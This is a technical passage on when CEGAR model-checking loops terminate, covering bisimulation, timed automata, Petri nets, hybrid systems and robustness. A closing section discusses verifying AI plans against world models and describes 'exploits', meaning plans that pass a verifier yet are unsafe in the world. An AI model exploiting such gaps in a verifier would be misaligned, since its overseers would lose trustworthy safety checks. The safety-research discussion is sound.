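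Competition results also suggest that no single tool is best at everything. The main contest for software verifiers is SV-COMP, which held its 15th edition in 2026. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the competition report, describes it as the largest comparative evaluation of such tools so far. For checking whether C programs can reach a failure, SV-COMP (2026) ranked CPAchecker first, ESBMC-kind second and Symbiotic third. Symbiotic came first for memory safety. The overall winner was Ultimate Automizer, a tool based on trace abstraction, which according to its developers had also won in each of the previous three years. The organisers normalise scores when they combine categories, so a tool can win overall by doing well across many kinds of task.

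If every method in a portfolio keeps getting more time, the portfolio finishes whenever at least one of them would. But a portfolio of sound methods is itself a sound method, so by the argument from two-counter machines, it still never finishes on some programs.

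## Infinite systems on which the loop still ends

On a finite system with n states, refinement ends because every round adds a class and each class contains at least one state, so there are never more than n classes. A similar argument works on an infinite system if the states fall into q groups, which may themselves be infinite, and the loop never puts two states from the same group in different classes. Each class is then a union of groups, so there are never more than q classes, and a loop that starts with k classes makes at most q − k refinements.

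### States with the same future

Bisimulation provides suitable groups of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues define a bisimulation as a symmetric relation between states that meets two requirements. Related states must agree on the basic conditions used in the property, such as whether the state is a failure. If one of them can take a step, the other must be able to take the same kind of step to a state related to the first one's successor. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

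The bisimulation quotient is the existential abstraction that puts two states in the same class exactly when they are bisimilar. If one state in a class can step into another class, every state in the first class can, so every abstract path has a concrete match and none is spurious.

The ticket protocol, one of Păsăreanu and colleagues' test cases, is an infinite system with a finite quotient. It controls access to a critical section, a piece of code that only one process may execute at a time. To enter, a process draws a ticket numbered one higher than the last and waits until a display shows its number. When it leaves, it adds 1 to the display. The numbers grow without limit, but only the differences between them affect what the processes can do next, so adding 100 to every ticket and to the display changes nothing. With three processes, the next ticket is never more than three ahead of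 the display, so only finitely many combinations of differences occur.

Refinement keeps bisimilar states together only if it chooses its splits carefully. When an abstract step from class A to class B is spurious, the tool can separate the members of A that have a step into B from those that have none. If B is a union of whole groups of bisimilar states, bisimilar members of A either all have such a step or all lack one, so the split keeps the groups whole. Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin (2005), in *A classification of symbolic transition systems*, define five increasingly broad classes of infinite systems with some finite structure. The narrowest consists of systems with finite bisimulation quotients, which a tool can analyse by repeatedly computing predecessors and combining sets of states with "and", "or" and "not".

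Other ways of splitting can separate bisimilar states. Clarke and colleagues' rule of grouping irrelevant states with bad ones, for example, may separate an irrelevant state from a bisimilar dead end. On a finite system this adds at most some classes, but on an infinite one it removes the limit of q − k. In the forward refinement that Ball and colleagues studied, the predicates x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on separate states that all stay in the program's first loop forever and are therefore bisimilar.

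### Safety needs fewer distinctions

A finite bisimulation quotient is enough for termination but not necessary, because bisimulation preserves more than a safety proof requires. Jhala and McMillan's countdown program has infinitely many groups of bisimilar states. A state with x = 5 leaves the while loop after five passes and one with x = 6 after six, so states with different positive values of x are not bisimilar. But three predicates are enough to prove the program safe, because the proof doesn't depend on how many passes remain.

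Păsăreanu and colleagues make the same point about over-approximating tools, which can prove safety with abstractions coarser than the quotient. A tool that always builds the quotient may therefore run forever on a program that another tool proves safe in a few rounds. But the quotient-building tool can be guaranteed in advance to terminate on a whole class of systems if their quotients are known to be finite.

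### A finished model that the tool does not recognise

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove a termination theorem for their method, which explores the program's real transitions. The theorem assumes breadth-first search. On any program, some round visits every combination of basic conditions that the program can reach, so the method eventually reports any real failure. If the reachable part of the quotient is finite, some round builds a structure bisimilar to the whole system, even if the unreachable states fall into infinitely many groups.

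The proof shows that the predicates eventually separate any two states that are not bisimilar, provided the search keeps visiting at least one of them. Two such states differ after finitely many steps. If they differ immediately, the starting predicates separate them. Otherwise, some step takes them to states that differ one step sooner. Once the predicates separate those successors, the method detects that the step is imprecise, and its next refinement adds a weakest precondition that separates the original pair.

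The method may skip a state that looks like one it has already visited. Because the search is breadth-first, the earlier state is no farther from the start than the skipped one, and only finitely many states are that close. So if the method skips the same state in infinitely many rounds, it must match that state to a single earlier state in infinitely many of them, and the proof can continue with that earlier state.

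The theorem guarantees that the right structure will appear, but not that the method will then stop. The method declares a program safe only after a round that adds no predicates, and unreachable states can keep causing it to add more. This is why it never finished on the corrected Remote Agent model, even though that model's reachable quotient is finite.

The ticket protocol with three processes shows a milder form of the problem:

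| Round | Concrete states explored | Abstract states stored | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 31 | 5 |
| 3 | 58 | 31 | 1 |
| 4 | 58 | 31 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 31 | 0 |

The exploration stopped growing in round 2, but the proof came only in round 5. An equal number of stored states in two rounds doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because each round explores only some of the program's behaviour. Adding predicates can even make the search lose states. In one of Păsăreanu and colleagues' examples, the second round has an extra predicate but misses a state with x = 4 that the first round visits. They suspect that a weaker stopping test could still be sound, but leave the question to future work.

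The distinction between reachable and unreachable states also underlies Păsăreanu and colleagues' doubt about the completeness claim in Namjoshi and Kurshan's *Syntactic Program Transformations for Automatic Abstraction* (2000). The apparent counterexample is the program with one reachable state, so the quotient of its reachable states has a single group. But an unreachable state with y = m and x = −1 leaves the loop after m + 1 passes, so each m gives a different group. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not identify a mistake in the proof, and the two results would be compatible if the claim refers to the quotient of all states.

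### Twenty-eight regions for two clocks

Timed automata have a finite quotient even though they have uncountably many states. Alur and Dill describe them in *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994). A timed automaton has finitely many locations and finitely many clocks, which all advance at the same rate. A transition between locations may compare clocks with constants and may reset some clocks to 0. A state consists of a location and a real number for each clock.

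Most differences between clock values never affect which transitions are possible. If all the constants are whole numbers, the whole-number part of each clock determines which comparisons hold now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. And once a clock has passed the largest constant that the automaton compares it with, its exact value no longer matters. Alur and Dill therefore put two sets of clock values in the same region if they agree on three things:

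- for each clock, its whole-number part, or the fact that it has passed its largest constant;
- for each clock that has not passed its largest constant, whether it is exactly a whole number;
- for each pair of such clocks, the order of their fractional parts.

Their example has two clocks, x and y. The largest constant is 2 for x and 1 for y. On a plot with x horizontal and y vertical, the regions are points, line segments and open areas.

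There are 6 points, where x is 0, 1 or 2 and y is 0 or 1. There are 14 segments: 6 horizontal ones where y is a whole number, 6 vertical ones where x is a whole number, and 2 diagonal ones where the fractional parts are equal. Some segments extend without limit, such as y = 0 with x > 2. There are also 8 open areas. The diagonals cut each of the two unit squares into two triangles, and in the other four areas at least one clock has passed its largest constant. That makes 28 regions.

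States in the same location and region are bisimilar as long as the relation doesn't record how much time passes. For example, x = 0.3, y = 0.7 and x = 0.1, y = 0.2 are in the same region. In both cases y reaches 1 before x does, after 0.3 time units in the first and 0.8 in the second. Any delay from one state has a matching delay from the other that leads to the same region.

Alur and Dill also work through a small automaton with four locations, s₀ to s₃, which compares its two clocks, x and y, only with 1. The same count gives 18 regions, and so at most 72 combinations of location and region. The transition from s₀ to s₁ resets y, one from s₁ to s₂ requires y = 1, and one from s₂ to s₃ requires x < 1. Some time passes before the first transition and nothing resets x, so x is already above 1 when y reaches 1, and the automaton can never go from s₂ to s₃. In the finite quotient, the only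 region in which the automaton can enter s₂ is y = 1, x > 1, and no transition leads out of it.

For a timed automaton, a refinement loop that splits classes only by their predecessors never splits a region, so it must end. But the number of regions grows quickly. Alur and Dill's general bound is the number of possible orders of the clocks, multiplied by 2(2c + 2) for each clock, where c is that clock's largest constant. For the two clocks above this gives 192, well over the actual 28. If both largest constants were 1,000, there would be about six million regions. Fractional constants also increase the number of regions, because the method first multiplies all constants by a common denominator.

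Finiteness also depends on the clocks running at the same rate. Rectangular automata, whose variables may change at any rate within fixed limits, need further restrictions.

### Well-quasi-orders and Petri nets

Some systems have infinitely many groups of bisimilar states, but an order on their states still guarantees that a search ends. A well-quasi-order is a relation ≤ in which every element is related to itself, a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c, and every infinite sequence contains an element that is ≤ a later one. The usual order on the non-negative integers is a well-quasi-order because no sequence of them can decrease forever, but the usual order on all integers is not, because no element of 0, −1, −2, … is ≤ a later one. Fixed-length lists of non-negative integers, compared entry by entry, also form a well-quasi-order.

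Finite quotients are a special case of this condition. Abdulla notes in *Well (and Better) Quasi-Ordered Transition Systems* (2010) that an equivalence relation is a well-quasi-order exactly when it has finitely many classes.

The system must also be monotonic, meaning that if a state *s* can step to *s′*, every larger state *t* can step to some state at least as large as *s′*. As *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014) explains, any finite run from *s* then has a matching run from *t* that stays at least as large at each step.

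Petri nets satisfy both conditions. A Petri net has a fixed set of places that hold tokens. A transition removes one token from each of its input places and adds one to each of its output places, and it can happen only if every input place has a token. Extra tokens never prevent a transition, so the system is monotonic.

Abdulla's example is a lock shared by any number of processes. Tokens in W represent waiting processes, tokens in C represent processes in the critical section, and a token in L means the lock is free. Entering removes one token from L and one from W and adds one to C, and leaving does the reverse. At the start, L has one token, W has any number and C has none. The failure states have at least two tokens in C.

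The search works backwards from failure. It doesn't list failure states individually, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it stores the smallest ones, which here means the single state CC, and treats everything larger as included. For each stored state, it finds the smallest states from which one step leads to that state or a larger one:

| Stored state | Before a process enters | Before a process leaves |
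|---|---|---|
| CC | LWC (new) | CCC (includes CC) |
| LWC | LLWW (new) | CC (already stored) |
| LLWW | LLLWWW (includes LLWW) | LWC (already stored) |

Nothing new can be added after three rows. A state can lead to failure only if it contains CC, LWC or LLWW. The starting states have no token in C and only one in L, so they contain none of the three. This proves the protocol safe for every number of processes, without predicates or refinement.

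The search ends on every Petri net. It discards any new state that is ≥ a state already stored, so an endless search would store an infinite sequence in which no earlier state is ≤ a later one. No such sequence exists, because ≤ is a well-quasi-order.

This argument gives no limit on the number of steps. With two places, a search could store (1, 0), then (0, N), (0, N − 1) and so on down to (0, 0). This sequence always ends, but N can be as large as we like. Bounding the number of steps requires knowing how quickly the stored states can grow, whereas a finite quotient with q groups limits refinement to q − k rounds without that information.

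The method also covers many protocols in which identical processes follow the same finite set of rules. A state records how many processes are in each local state. Abdulla's list of applications includes broadcast protocols, cache coherence protocols (which keep copies of data consistent), and systems whose channels may lose messages. Message loss helps because a channel with extra messages can drop them and then behave like one without them. In 1998 Abdulla and colleagues extended the approach to systems with any number of processes, each with its own real-valued clock.

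### Refinement when extra processes get in the way

Many protocols are not monotonic, because a process sometimes has to check that no other process is in a certain state. Suppose a process in state B can move to the failure state F only if no process is in state A. The move is possible with one process in B and none in A. Adding a process in A prevents it, so the larger state lacks a move that the smaller one has.

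Monotonic abstraction restores monotonicity by letting a transition delete any processes that block it. The backward search then ends, as it does for Petri nets, but it may find spurious counterexamples because the abstraction over-approximates the system. Suppose the protocol always starts with one process in A that never leaves, and any number in B. No real run reaches F, because the process in A blocks the move from B to F, but the abstraction can delete that process and then make the move.

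Constrained monotonic abstraction, which Abdulla and co-authors introduced in 2010, adds a refinement loop. The loop extracts a set of states, called a safety zone, from each spurious counterexample, and the next abstraction may not delete processes if doing so would take a state out of the zone. In the example, a suitable zone contains all states with at least one process in A. The protocol starts inside this zone, and the abstraction can no longer delete the last process in A, so the next search finds no path to F.

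Each search still ends after such a restriction, because the restricted order is still a well-quasi-order. Any infinite sequence of states has infinitely many members inside the zone or infinitely many outside it. Among these, some earlier state is ≤ a later one, and both are on the same side of the boundary. The same reasoning applies when there are several zones.

None of this limits how many zones the refinement loop may need. No proof can guarantee that the loop ends on every protocol of this kind, because these protocols can simulate a two-counter machine. The number of processes in state A can serve as one counter and the number in another state as the second, and checking that no process is in A tests whether the first counter is 0. If the machine halts, it does so after finitely many steps, so a large enough number of processes can carry out the whole run. Safety is therefore undecidable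 for these protocols, as it is for programs with unbounded integers.

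## Hybrid systems and the effect of a safety margin

Most controllers for vehicles and machinery are hybrid systems, because their software changes mode in single steps while speeds, temperatures and positions vary smoothly. Timed automata are a simple case, whose only continuous quantities are clocks. Refinement terminates on timed automata because their states can be sorted into a finite number of groups, but systems with more general motion usually have no such grouping. Refinement can still terminate on these systems if their behaviour stays some distance from failure.

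### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton has finitely many locations and finitely many real-valued variables. Each location has a differential equation, which gives the rate at which the variables change there, and an invariant, which here means a condition that must hold while the system stays in the location. Each transition between locations has a guard, which is the condition under which the system may take it, and possibly a reset, which changes some variables. A state consists of a location and a value for each variable.

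A thermostat needs two locations and one variable, the room temperature x in °C. With time in minutes, it might look like this:

| Location | Rate of change of x | Invariant | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | (10 − x)/10 | x ≥ 18 | to "on" when x = 18 |
| on | (30 − x)/10 | x ≤ 22 | to "off" when x = 22 |

The room cools towards 10°C when the heater is off and warms towards 30°C when it is on. If the system starts in the "off" location at 20°C, the room cools to 18°C, takes about four minutes to warm to 22°C, and then alternates between these two limits forever. The system has two locations but passes through infinitely many states.

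The refinement loop needs single steps, so it treats a stretch of continuous motion followed by a switch as one transition. To check whether an abstract step has a concrete match, a tool has to determine where the motion can lead from every state in a class.

### Steering a car away from a canal

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, extended the refinement loop to hybrid systems. In their running example, a car drives along a road at a constant speed of 2. The road spans x = −1 to x = 1, with a border on each side, and there is a canal at x = −2. The car starts anywhere on the road, heading up to 45° to either side. When it enters the left border, the controller turns it to the right until it is back on the road, and then to the left for half as long, which straightens it. On the right border the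 controller does the reverse. The goal is to prove that the car never enters the canal.

The first abstraction has eight abstract states. Six of the seven locations have one each, and the starting location has two, one for the initial states and one for the other states. The abstraction copies the switches between locations and ignores the motion.

In the first counterexample, the car goes from its start to the left border and then into the canal. The tool has two ways to test each step. The coarse method looks for the smallest distance between the target states and any trajectory from the source states. If that distance is greater than zero, the step is impossible. Otherwise, the method keeps the whole target class. The precise method encloses all the trajectories in polyhedra and intersects these with the target class, which takes much longer.

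Some cars start at the edge of the road, so the coarse method cannot rule out the step to the left border. The precise method computes which states of the left border the car can enter from its start, and the tool splits the class into this reached part and the remainder. The coarse method then finds that no trajectory from the reached part gets as far as x = −2. The tool therefore deletes the abstract transition from the reached part to the canal, which eliminates the counterexample.

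The remainder still has a transition to the canal, and the next two counterexamples go through it. In one, the car visits the right border, turns back and overshoots into the left border. The other is the same except that the car visits the left border first. The tool splits three more classes and finds that a correction never carries the car across to the opposite border. After these three counterexamples, the abstraction has twelve states and no path to the canal.

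The first abstraction had only two cycle-free paths to the canal, but the tool had to refute three, because splitting every class on a cycle can turn the cycle into a new path. The longer journal version, *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, therefore tests short fragments before whole counterexamples. If a sequence of two steps is impossible, every counterexample that contains it is spurious, and the tool can remove them all at once.

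The journal version also reports results for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance behind another. The model has four gears, two driving modes and a collision location, and its motion is non-linear:

| Example | Method | Counterexamples | Precise computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Precise method only | 3 | 5 | 185 s |
| Steering | Both methods | 3 | 3 | 69 s |
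| Steering | Both methods, fragments first | 2 | 1 | 20 s |
| Cruise control | CheckMate, an existing tool | – | – | 728 s |
| Cruise control | Both methods | 46 | 11 | 495 s |
| Cruise control | Both methods, fragments first | 10 | 1 | 43 s |

The precise computations take nearly all the time, so avoiding them produces the savings. Both models are small and safe, and they provide little evidence about how often refinement terminates on other systems. Clarke and colleagues note that on a safe system the loop may have to explore every possible counterexample and may not terminate.

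### Endless splits and an inexact test

Refinement must end on a finite system because four premises hold, but two of them fail for hybrid systems. The set of states that refinement splits is infinite, and the test for spurious counterexamples is inexact.

Suppose a ball starts with speed 1 and loses half its speed at each bounce, and failure means that its speed is exactly 0. The ball is safe, because halving a positive number never gives 0. Now suppose a tool splits classes by exactly which states the ball can reach. It separates speed ½ from all the others, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. After each split, the remaining class contains both 0 and the ball's next speed, so there is always another spurious counterexample, even though the single condition "speed > 0" would complete the proof. Limiting the range of the integers in a program restored termination, at least in principle, but here all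 the speeds already lie between 0 and 1 and the splitting still never ends.

The inexact test causes a different problem. Clarke and colleagues point out that tools can compute successor states exactly only for certain kinds of hybrid system. For the rest, a tool computes an over-approximation, so the answer "safe" is still correct. But if the computed set overlaps the failure states, the counterexample may be real or may only reflect computation error. An under-approximation can sometimes confirm that the counterexample is real, because any failure state in it is certainly reachable.

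If neither computation shows whether the counterexample is real, the procedure stops. The loop has then ended without a proof or a confirmed counterexample, which isn't the kind of termination that matters. The procedure can instead repeat the test with ever tighter sets, but this may go on forever.

An inexact test can help refinement terminate. The journal version includes a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter about strings of the letters M, I and U. Starting from MI, a player may add U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The question is whether MU can appear. Clarke and colleagues start with two classes, one for strings whose number of I's leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and one for all other strings. According to them, refining with exact successors would never terminate. They use a cruder rule, which allows any step that leaves the remainder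 unchanged or doubles it. Splitting the second class once then gives one class for each remainder. The start has remainder 1, MU has remainder 0, and doubling never turns 1 or 2 into 0, so MU cannot appear. The cruder rule works because it discards everything the proof doesn't need, but a person had to devise it.

### Where reachability stops being decidable

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) showed that an algorithm can always decide whether an initialised rectangular automaton, a type of hybrid automaton, reaches a failure. In a rectangular automaton, each location gives every variable a fixed range of possible rates, and all conditions compare single variables with constants. The automaton is initialised if every transition that changes a variable's range of rates also resets that variable to a value in a fixed range.

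The thermostat is not rectangular, because its rate of change depends on the temperature. But between 18°C and 22°C the room warms or cools at 0.8 to 1.2 degrees per minute. Replacing the equations with these ranges gives a rectangular automaton that has every behaviour of the thermostat and some extra ones. This automaton also counts as initialised, because the heater switches only at exactly 18°C or 22°C, and resetting the temperature to the value it already has changes nothing.

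The decision method translates such an automaton into a timed automaton, which has a finite quotient. A variable that rises at rate 2 and has to reach 10 behaves like a clock that has to reach 5. If the rate can vary within a range, one variable can track the lowest possible value and another the highest. The resets are necessary because a value built up partly at one rate and partly at another no longer corresponds to a single clock reading.

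Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues prove that without the resets, the problem is undecidable even if every variable except one is an ordinary clock and the remaining variable can only switch between two rates, because such automata can simulate two-counter machines. The thermostat leaves the decidable class if the heater always runs for exactly five minutes instead of switching off at 22°C. In the rectangular version, the temperature can then have any value in some range when the heater switches off, and it keeps that value while its rate changes. An algorithm may still analyse this particular thermostat successfully, but the decidability theorem no longer guarantees it.

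### Seven halvings or none

The five-minute thermostat also shows why a margin matters. The heater always turns on when the room is at 18°C, so the room peaks at 30 − 12e^(−1/2), or about 22.72°C. A tool that computes the temperature in small time steps can only approximate this peak.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, use a standard bound on the error of such a calculation. With step size h, each step changes the bound as follows:

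new error = (1 + hℓ) × old error + ℓmh²/2.

Here m is an upper bound on how fast the variables change, and ℓ is an upper bound on how strongly their rate of change depends on their values. Over a time T, the errors from all the steps add up to at most (mh/2)(e^(ℓT) − 1). For the heater's five minutes, m is 1.2 and ℓ is 0.1, so the error is at most about 0.39h. Two hundred steps are enough to keep it below 0.01°C, and halving the step size halves the bound.

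The factor e^(ℓT) can make the bound useless over long periods. For an hour of continuous heating, it would be about 600 times as large. The thermostat avoids this because the room returns to exactly 18°C in every cycle, so the calculation can restart from there. In other systems, errors can build up from one switch to the next.

Suppose a tool works with a grid, and after it has halved the cells k times, the reachable set it computes extends at most 2^(−k)°C beyond the true one. Suppose also that failure begins 0.01°C above the highest temperature the system reaches. After six halvings the error may be as large as 0.0156°C, so the computed set may still include a failure state. After seven the error is at most about 0.0078°C, which is smaller than the margin, so the tool can prove the system safe. The margin doesn't have to be known in advance, because the tool can keep halving the cells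 until the computed set contains no failure states.

If failure instead means any temperature above the true maximum, the thermostat is still safe but has no safety margin. Any computed set that extends even slightly past that maximum includes failure states, so more halvings don't help unless they eliminate the overshoot entirely.

The steering example has a comfortable margin. A car that enters the left border at 45° follows an arc with a radius of about 2.55, which takes it 0.75 into the border before it turns back. This leaves 0.25 between the car and the canal, so fairly crude approximations are enough for a proof. Clarke and colleagues say that if a tool with tight approximations still cannot refute a spurious counterexample, the system probably has "a very slim error margin". They suggest that redesigning such a system may be better than risking a real failure.

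### The number of cells

Seven halvings divide each variable's range into 128 parts, so a uniform grid has 2¹⁴ cells (16,384) with two variables and 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) with six. A margin of 0.001 would take ten halvings, or 2⁶⁰ cells (about a quintillion) with six variables. A margin therefore guarantees that the process ends, but it may not end in a reasonable time.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a uniform grid for a simple vehicle with two position variables and a heading. The positions range over 50 and 40 units. Ten cells in each dimension give 1,000 cells, each 5 units long, 4 units wide and covering 36° of heading. Reducing the cell width to 0.01 in all three dimensions, with the heading in radians, would require about 12.6 billion cells.

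Most of these cells are usually unnecessary, because small cells matter only where the computed reachable set comes close to failure. Suppose a tool starts with a single cell and splits a cell by halving it in every dimension. The total after seven rounds depends on where it needs the detail:

| Cells that the tool splits | Two dimensions | Six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 16,384 | 4.4 trillion |
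| Only those along one side of the space | 382 | 70 billion |
| Only the one in a particular corner | 22 | 442 |

Counterexamples can show where this detail is needed, so refinement suits such problems better than a uniform grid. The savings are rarely as large as in the last row, though. If cells are too coarse early on a path, the computed set may already be too large by the time it comes near failure, and splitting cells there will not correct it. The tool then has to refine cells all along the path.

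*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a method of this kind for controllers that rely on a camera. It divides the possible starting states into cells and splits only those for which it has no answer yet. Some of these cells contain both starting states that satisfy the property and ones that violate it, while for others the computed reachable set is too loose. The method distinguishes the two cases with simulations that need little computation, then splits the cells with loose reachable sets only in the dimension through which the camera adds most to the looseness. Halving a cell in one dimension produces two cells, whereas halving it in six produces 64.

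Another approach chooses cells of different sizes from the start. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025), each abstract state has its own precision. One component proposes a fixed number of abstract states and precisions that work for a finite sample of concrete states. A second searches the whole space for a concrete state where the proposal fails. With k abstract states and n variables, the first component must choose k(n + 1) numbers, so even a small abstraction can be hard to find.

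### Guarantees for robust systems

A system is robust if it stays safe, or stays unsafe, after every sufficiently small change. The five-minute thermostat is robustly safe if unsafe temperatures begin 0.01°C above its maximum, but not if they begin immediately above it.

Robustness gives hybrid systems a guarantee somewhat like relative completeness for programs. Ratschan (2014), in *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems Is Quasi-decidable*, proves that an algorithm can give correct answers and terminate on every robust system in a very general class, though it may run forever on systems that are not robust. The halving argument explains why the algorithm terminates when a robust system is safe. For any safety margin, however small, some level of precision is enough to prove safety, and an algorithm that keeps increasing its precision will reach that level.

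As with Relax, the guarantee doesn't limit how long the tool may run. If it has made twenty halvings without an answer, it may need one more, or the system may have no margin. Ratschan argues that the method is useful in practice because well-designed systems are usually robust. That seems reasonable for a braking system with a generous safety distance, but it is an assumption about how engineers design systems, which the theorem doesn't establish.

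Delta-complete procedures always give an answer, but the answer may be weaker. Gao, Avigad and Clarke introduced the idea in 2012 for formulas about real numbers. The user chooses a positive number δ, and the procedure answers either that the system is safe or that some perturbation of size at most δ makes it unsafe. Only the first answer is exact, because the unperturbed system may still be safe when the procedure gives the second.

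The thermostat has a margin of 0.01°C, and in this example only the temperature at which failure begins can change. If δ is 0.005°C, no permitted change makes the system unsafe, so the procedure must answer "safe". If δ is 0.02°C, the failure temperature can drop below the highest temperature the system reaches, so both answers are correct and the procedure may give either. If the margin is zero, both answers are correct for every δ, however small, so the procedure never has to answer "safe".

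Gao, Kong and Chen (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply the idea to systems with complicated non-linear motion. They show that the delta-complete problem is decidable for a wide range of such systems, and their tool verified several models that other tools could not handle. However, the analysis is bounded, so a "safe" result covers only runs up to a chosen limit. They credit Martin Fränzle, whose 1999 paper is subtitled *An Ounce of Realism Can Save an Infinity of States*, with being among the first to recognise that robustness makes verification more tractable.

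A system with no safety margin can still be proved safe. The bouncing ball's speed gets arbitrarily close to 0, so any method that overestimates the reachable speeds by a fixed amount will include 0. But "speed > 0" holds at the start and after every bounce, which is enough to prove the ball safe. A tool that reasons with formulas may therefore succeed on a borderline system where a grid-based one never will.

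### Bounded searches

A limit on the length of runs can guarantee that refinement ends even without a margin. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, use such a limit for systems of several hybrid automata running in parallel. The user limits both the number of switches and the time the system can spend in a location before each switch.

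The method uses only the discrete structure to find a path to failure, then computes a set containing every state the continuous motion can reach along this path. If the set misses the failure states, the method adds a constraint that excludes the path and every extension of the part it has shown to be impossible. It never divides the continuous state space into finer cells. Only finitely many paths are within the limit, and each round excludes at least one, so the search must end.

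In the example, three objects move across a grid and sometimes have to switch cells together. Combining the three automata would give 216 locations and 1,164 transitions. Fourteen paths reach the failure location with at most five switches, but many differ only in the order of independent moves. The method reduces these paths to two cases, and for one of them it has to examine only 10 combined locations.

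The method answers either "safe" or "unknown". A "safe" answer does not cover longer runs. The method answers "unknown" as soon as one computed set overlaps the failure states, without trying to make that set more precise. It may therefore quickly answer "unknown" for a system with a narrow margin, even though a tighter computation would have proved the system safe.

### Strict inequalities and unbounded loops

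Recent work in logic builds robustness into the way a user states the problem. Abou El Wafa and Platzer require strict inequalities, such as x > 0, in whatever the user wants to prove, and weak ones, such as x ≥ 0, in the assumptions. A true strict inequality stays true after a small enough change to x, so the user doesn't have to specify a margin. The restriction rules out some models. For example, a controller can't test whether a temperature is exactly 18°C, but it can test whether it is between 17.9°C and 18.1°C. Abou El Wafa and Platzer argue that this loses little in practice, since no real sensor can measure a number exactly.

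Their main theorem is about reachability, or whether a system can get to some target. They prove that every true reachability claim of this restricted form has a proof that an algorithm can find, even if the system may have to repeat a loop any number of times. The argument resembles the one about halvings. For each n, the starting states from which the system can reach the target within n repetitions form an open set, so any state close enough to one of them is also in the set. If the possible starting states form a closed and bounded set, finitely many of these open sets cover it. The largest n among them works for every starting state, so the algorithm can replace the unlimited loop with n repetitions.

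If the target is a failure, the search therefore eventually finds every such robust failure. Proving safety is harder. A loop can set n to 0 and add 1 any number of times, so a claim that the system is always safe can amount to a claim about every whole number. No algorithm can confirm all true claims of that form. The strict inequalities don't change this, because the additions remain exact and n can grow without limit. If the range were bounded and every step introduced some error, a system could no longer distinguish infinitely many values of n.

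Robust safety is easier to prove for systems without loops. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that proof search can decide robust safety claims about a single differential equation over a limited time. Without robustness, many such claims are not even semi-decidable, meaning no algorithm can confirm all the true ones.

*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) extends a similar result to systems that repeat a loop. The theorem covers the continuous motion within each repetition, but the user or another tool must find an inductive invariant for the loop. If the claim that each repetition preserves this invariant is robustly true, the logic can prove the system safe.

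## A planner's exploit compared with a spurious counterexample

Every case so far starts with a complete description of the concrete system, such as a circuit design, a program or a set of equations, so a tool can test each abstract counterexample by calculation. A similar loop could make AI systems that act in the physical world safer. A tool would check each plan in a model of the world, and developers would correct the model whenever it proved wrong. But nobody has a complete description of the physical world, and a model of it can be wrong in a way that CEGAR's abstractions never are.

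### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of safety methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers.

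Any such proof is relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, with those effects "conservatively overapproximated" if feasible. Such a model would include everything that can happen in the world, which is the property that makes CEGAR sound. But for complex environments, developers may have to learn the model from data, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learning methods produce models that are confidently wrong in new situations. They suggest using a probability distribution over many possible models, though in most cases it can only be approximated.

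They also give a formula for including model error in a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. However, the bound ε has to hold for the plan the AI system actually chooses. A model that is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary use could still be wrong at every step of one particular plan.

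Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They argue that any AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This seems right, but the verifier might still not have such a model. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

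ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, develops tools for this kind of verification. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would stop focusing on controllers for physical systems and build a broader verification toolkit. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. His successor, Ammann, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proofs become easier to produce, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people must audit carefully.

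Ammann also wants the toolkit to return counterexamples when a proof certificate fails, so that AI agents can use them in their next attempt. This resembles the refinement loop, but these counterexamples can only show that a certificate fails within the model, not that the model omits something.

### Two ways for a model to be wrong

Suppose a verifier uses a world model to check a delivery robot's plan to cross a bridge. The verifier rejects a safe plan if the model includes a collapse that could never happen. It may also pass an unsafe plan because the model omits a collapse that could happen. Here, an exploit is a plan that passes as safe in the world model but is unsafe in the world, whether or not the planner has any harmful aim. A patch is a change to the model in response to an exploit.

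CEGAR deals with the first error. The imaginary collapse is a spurious counterexample, and refinement removes it, which makes the model useful again. Repairing the second error means adding a behaviour, which splitting classes can't do. Every path in the refined abstraction already had a counterpart in the coarser one, so a model with no collapse in it still has none after any number of splits.

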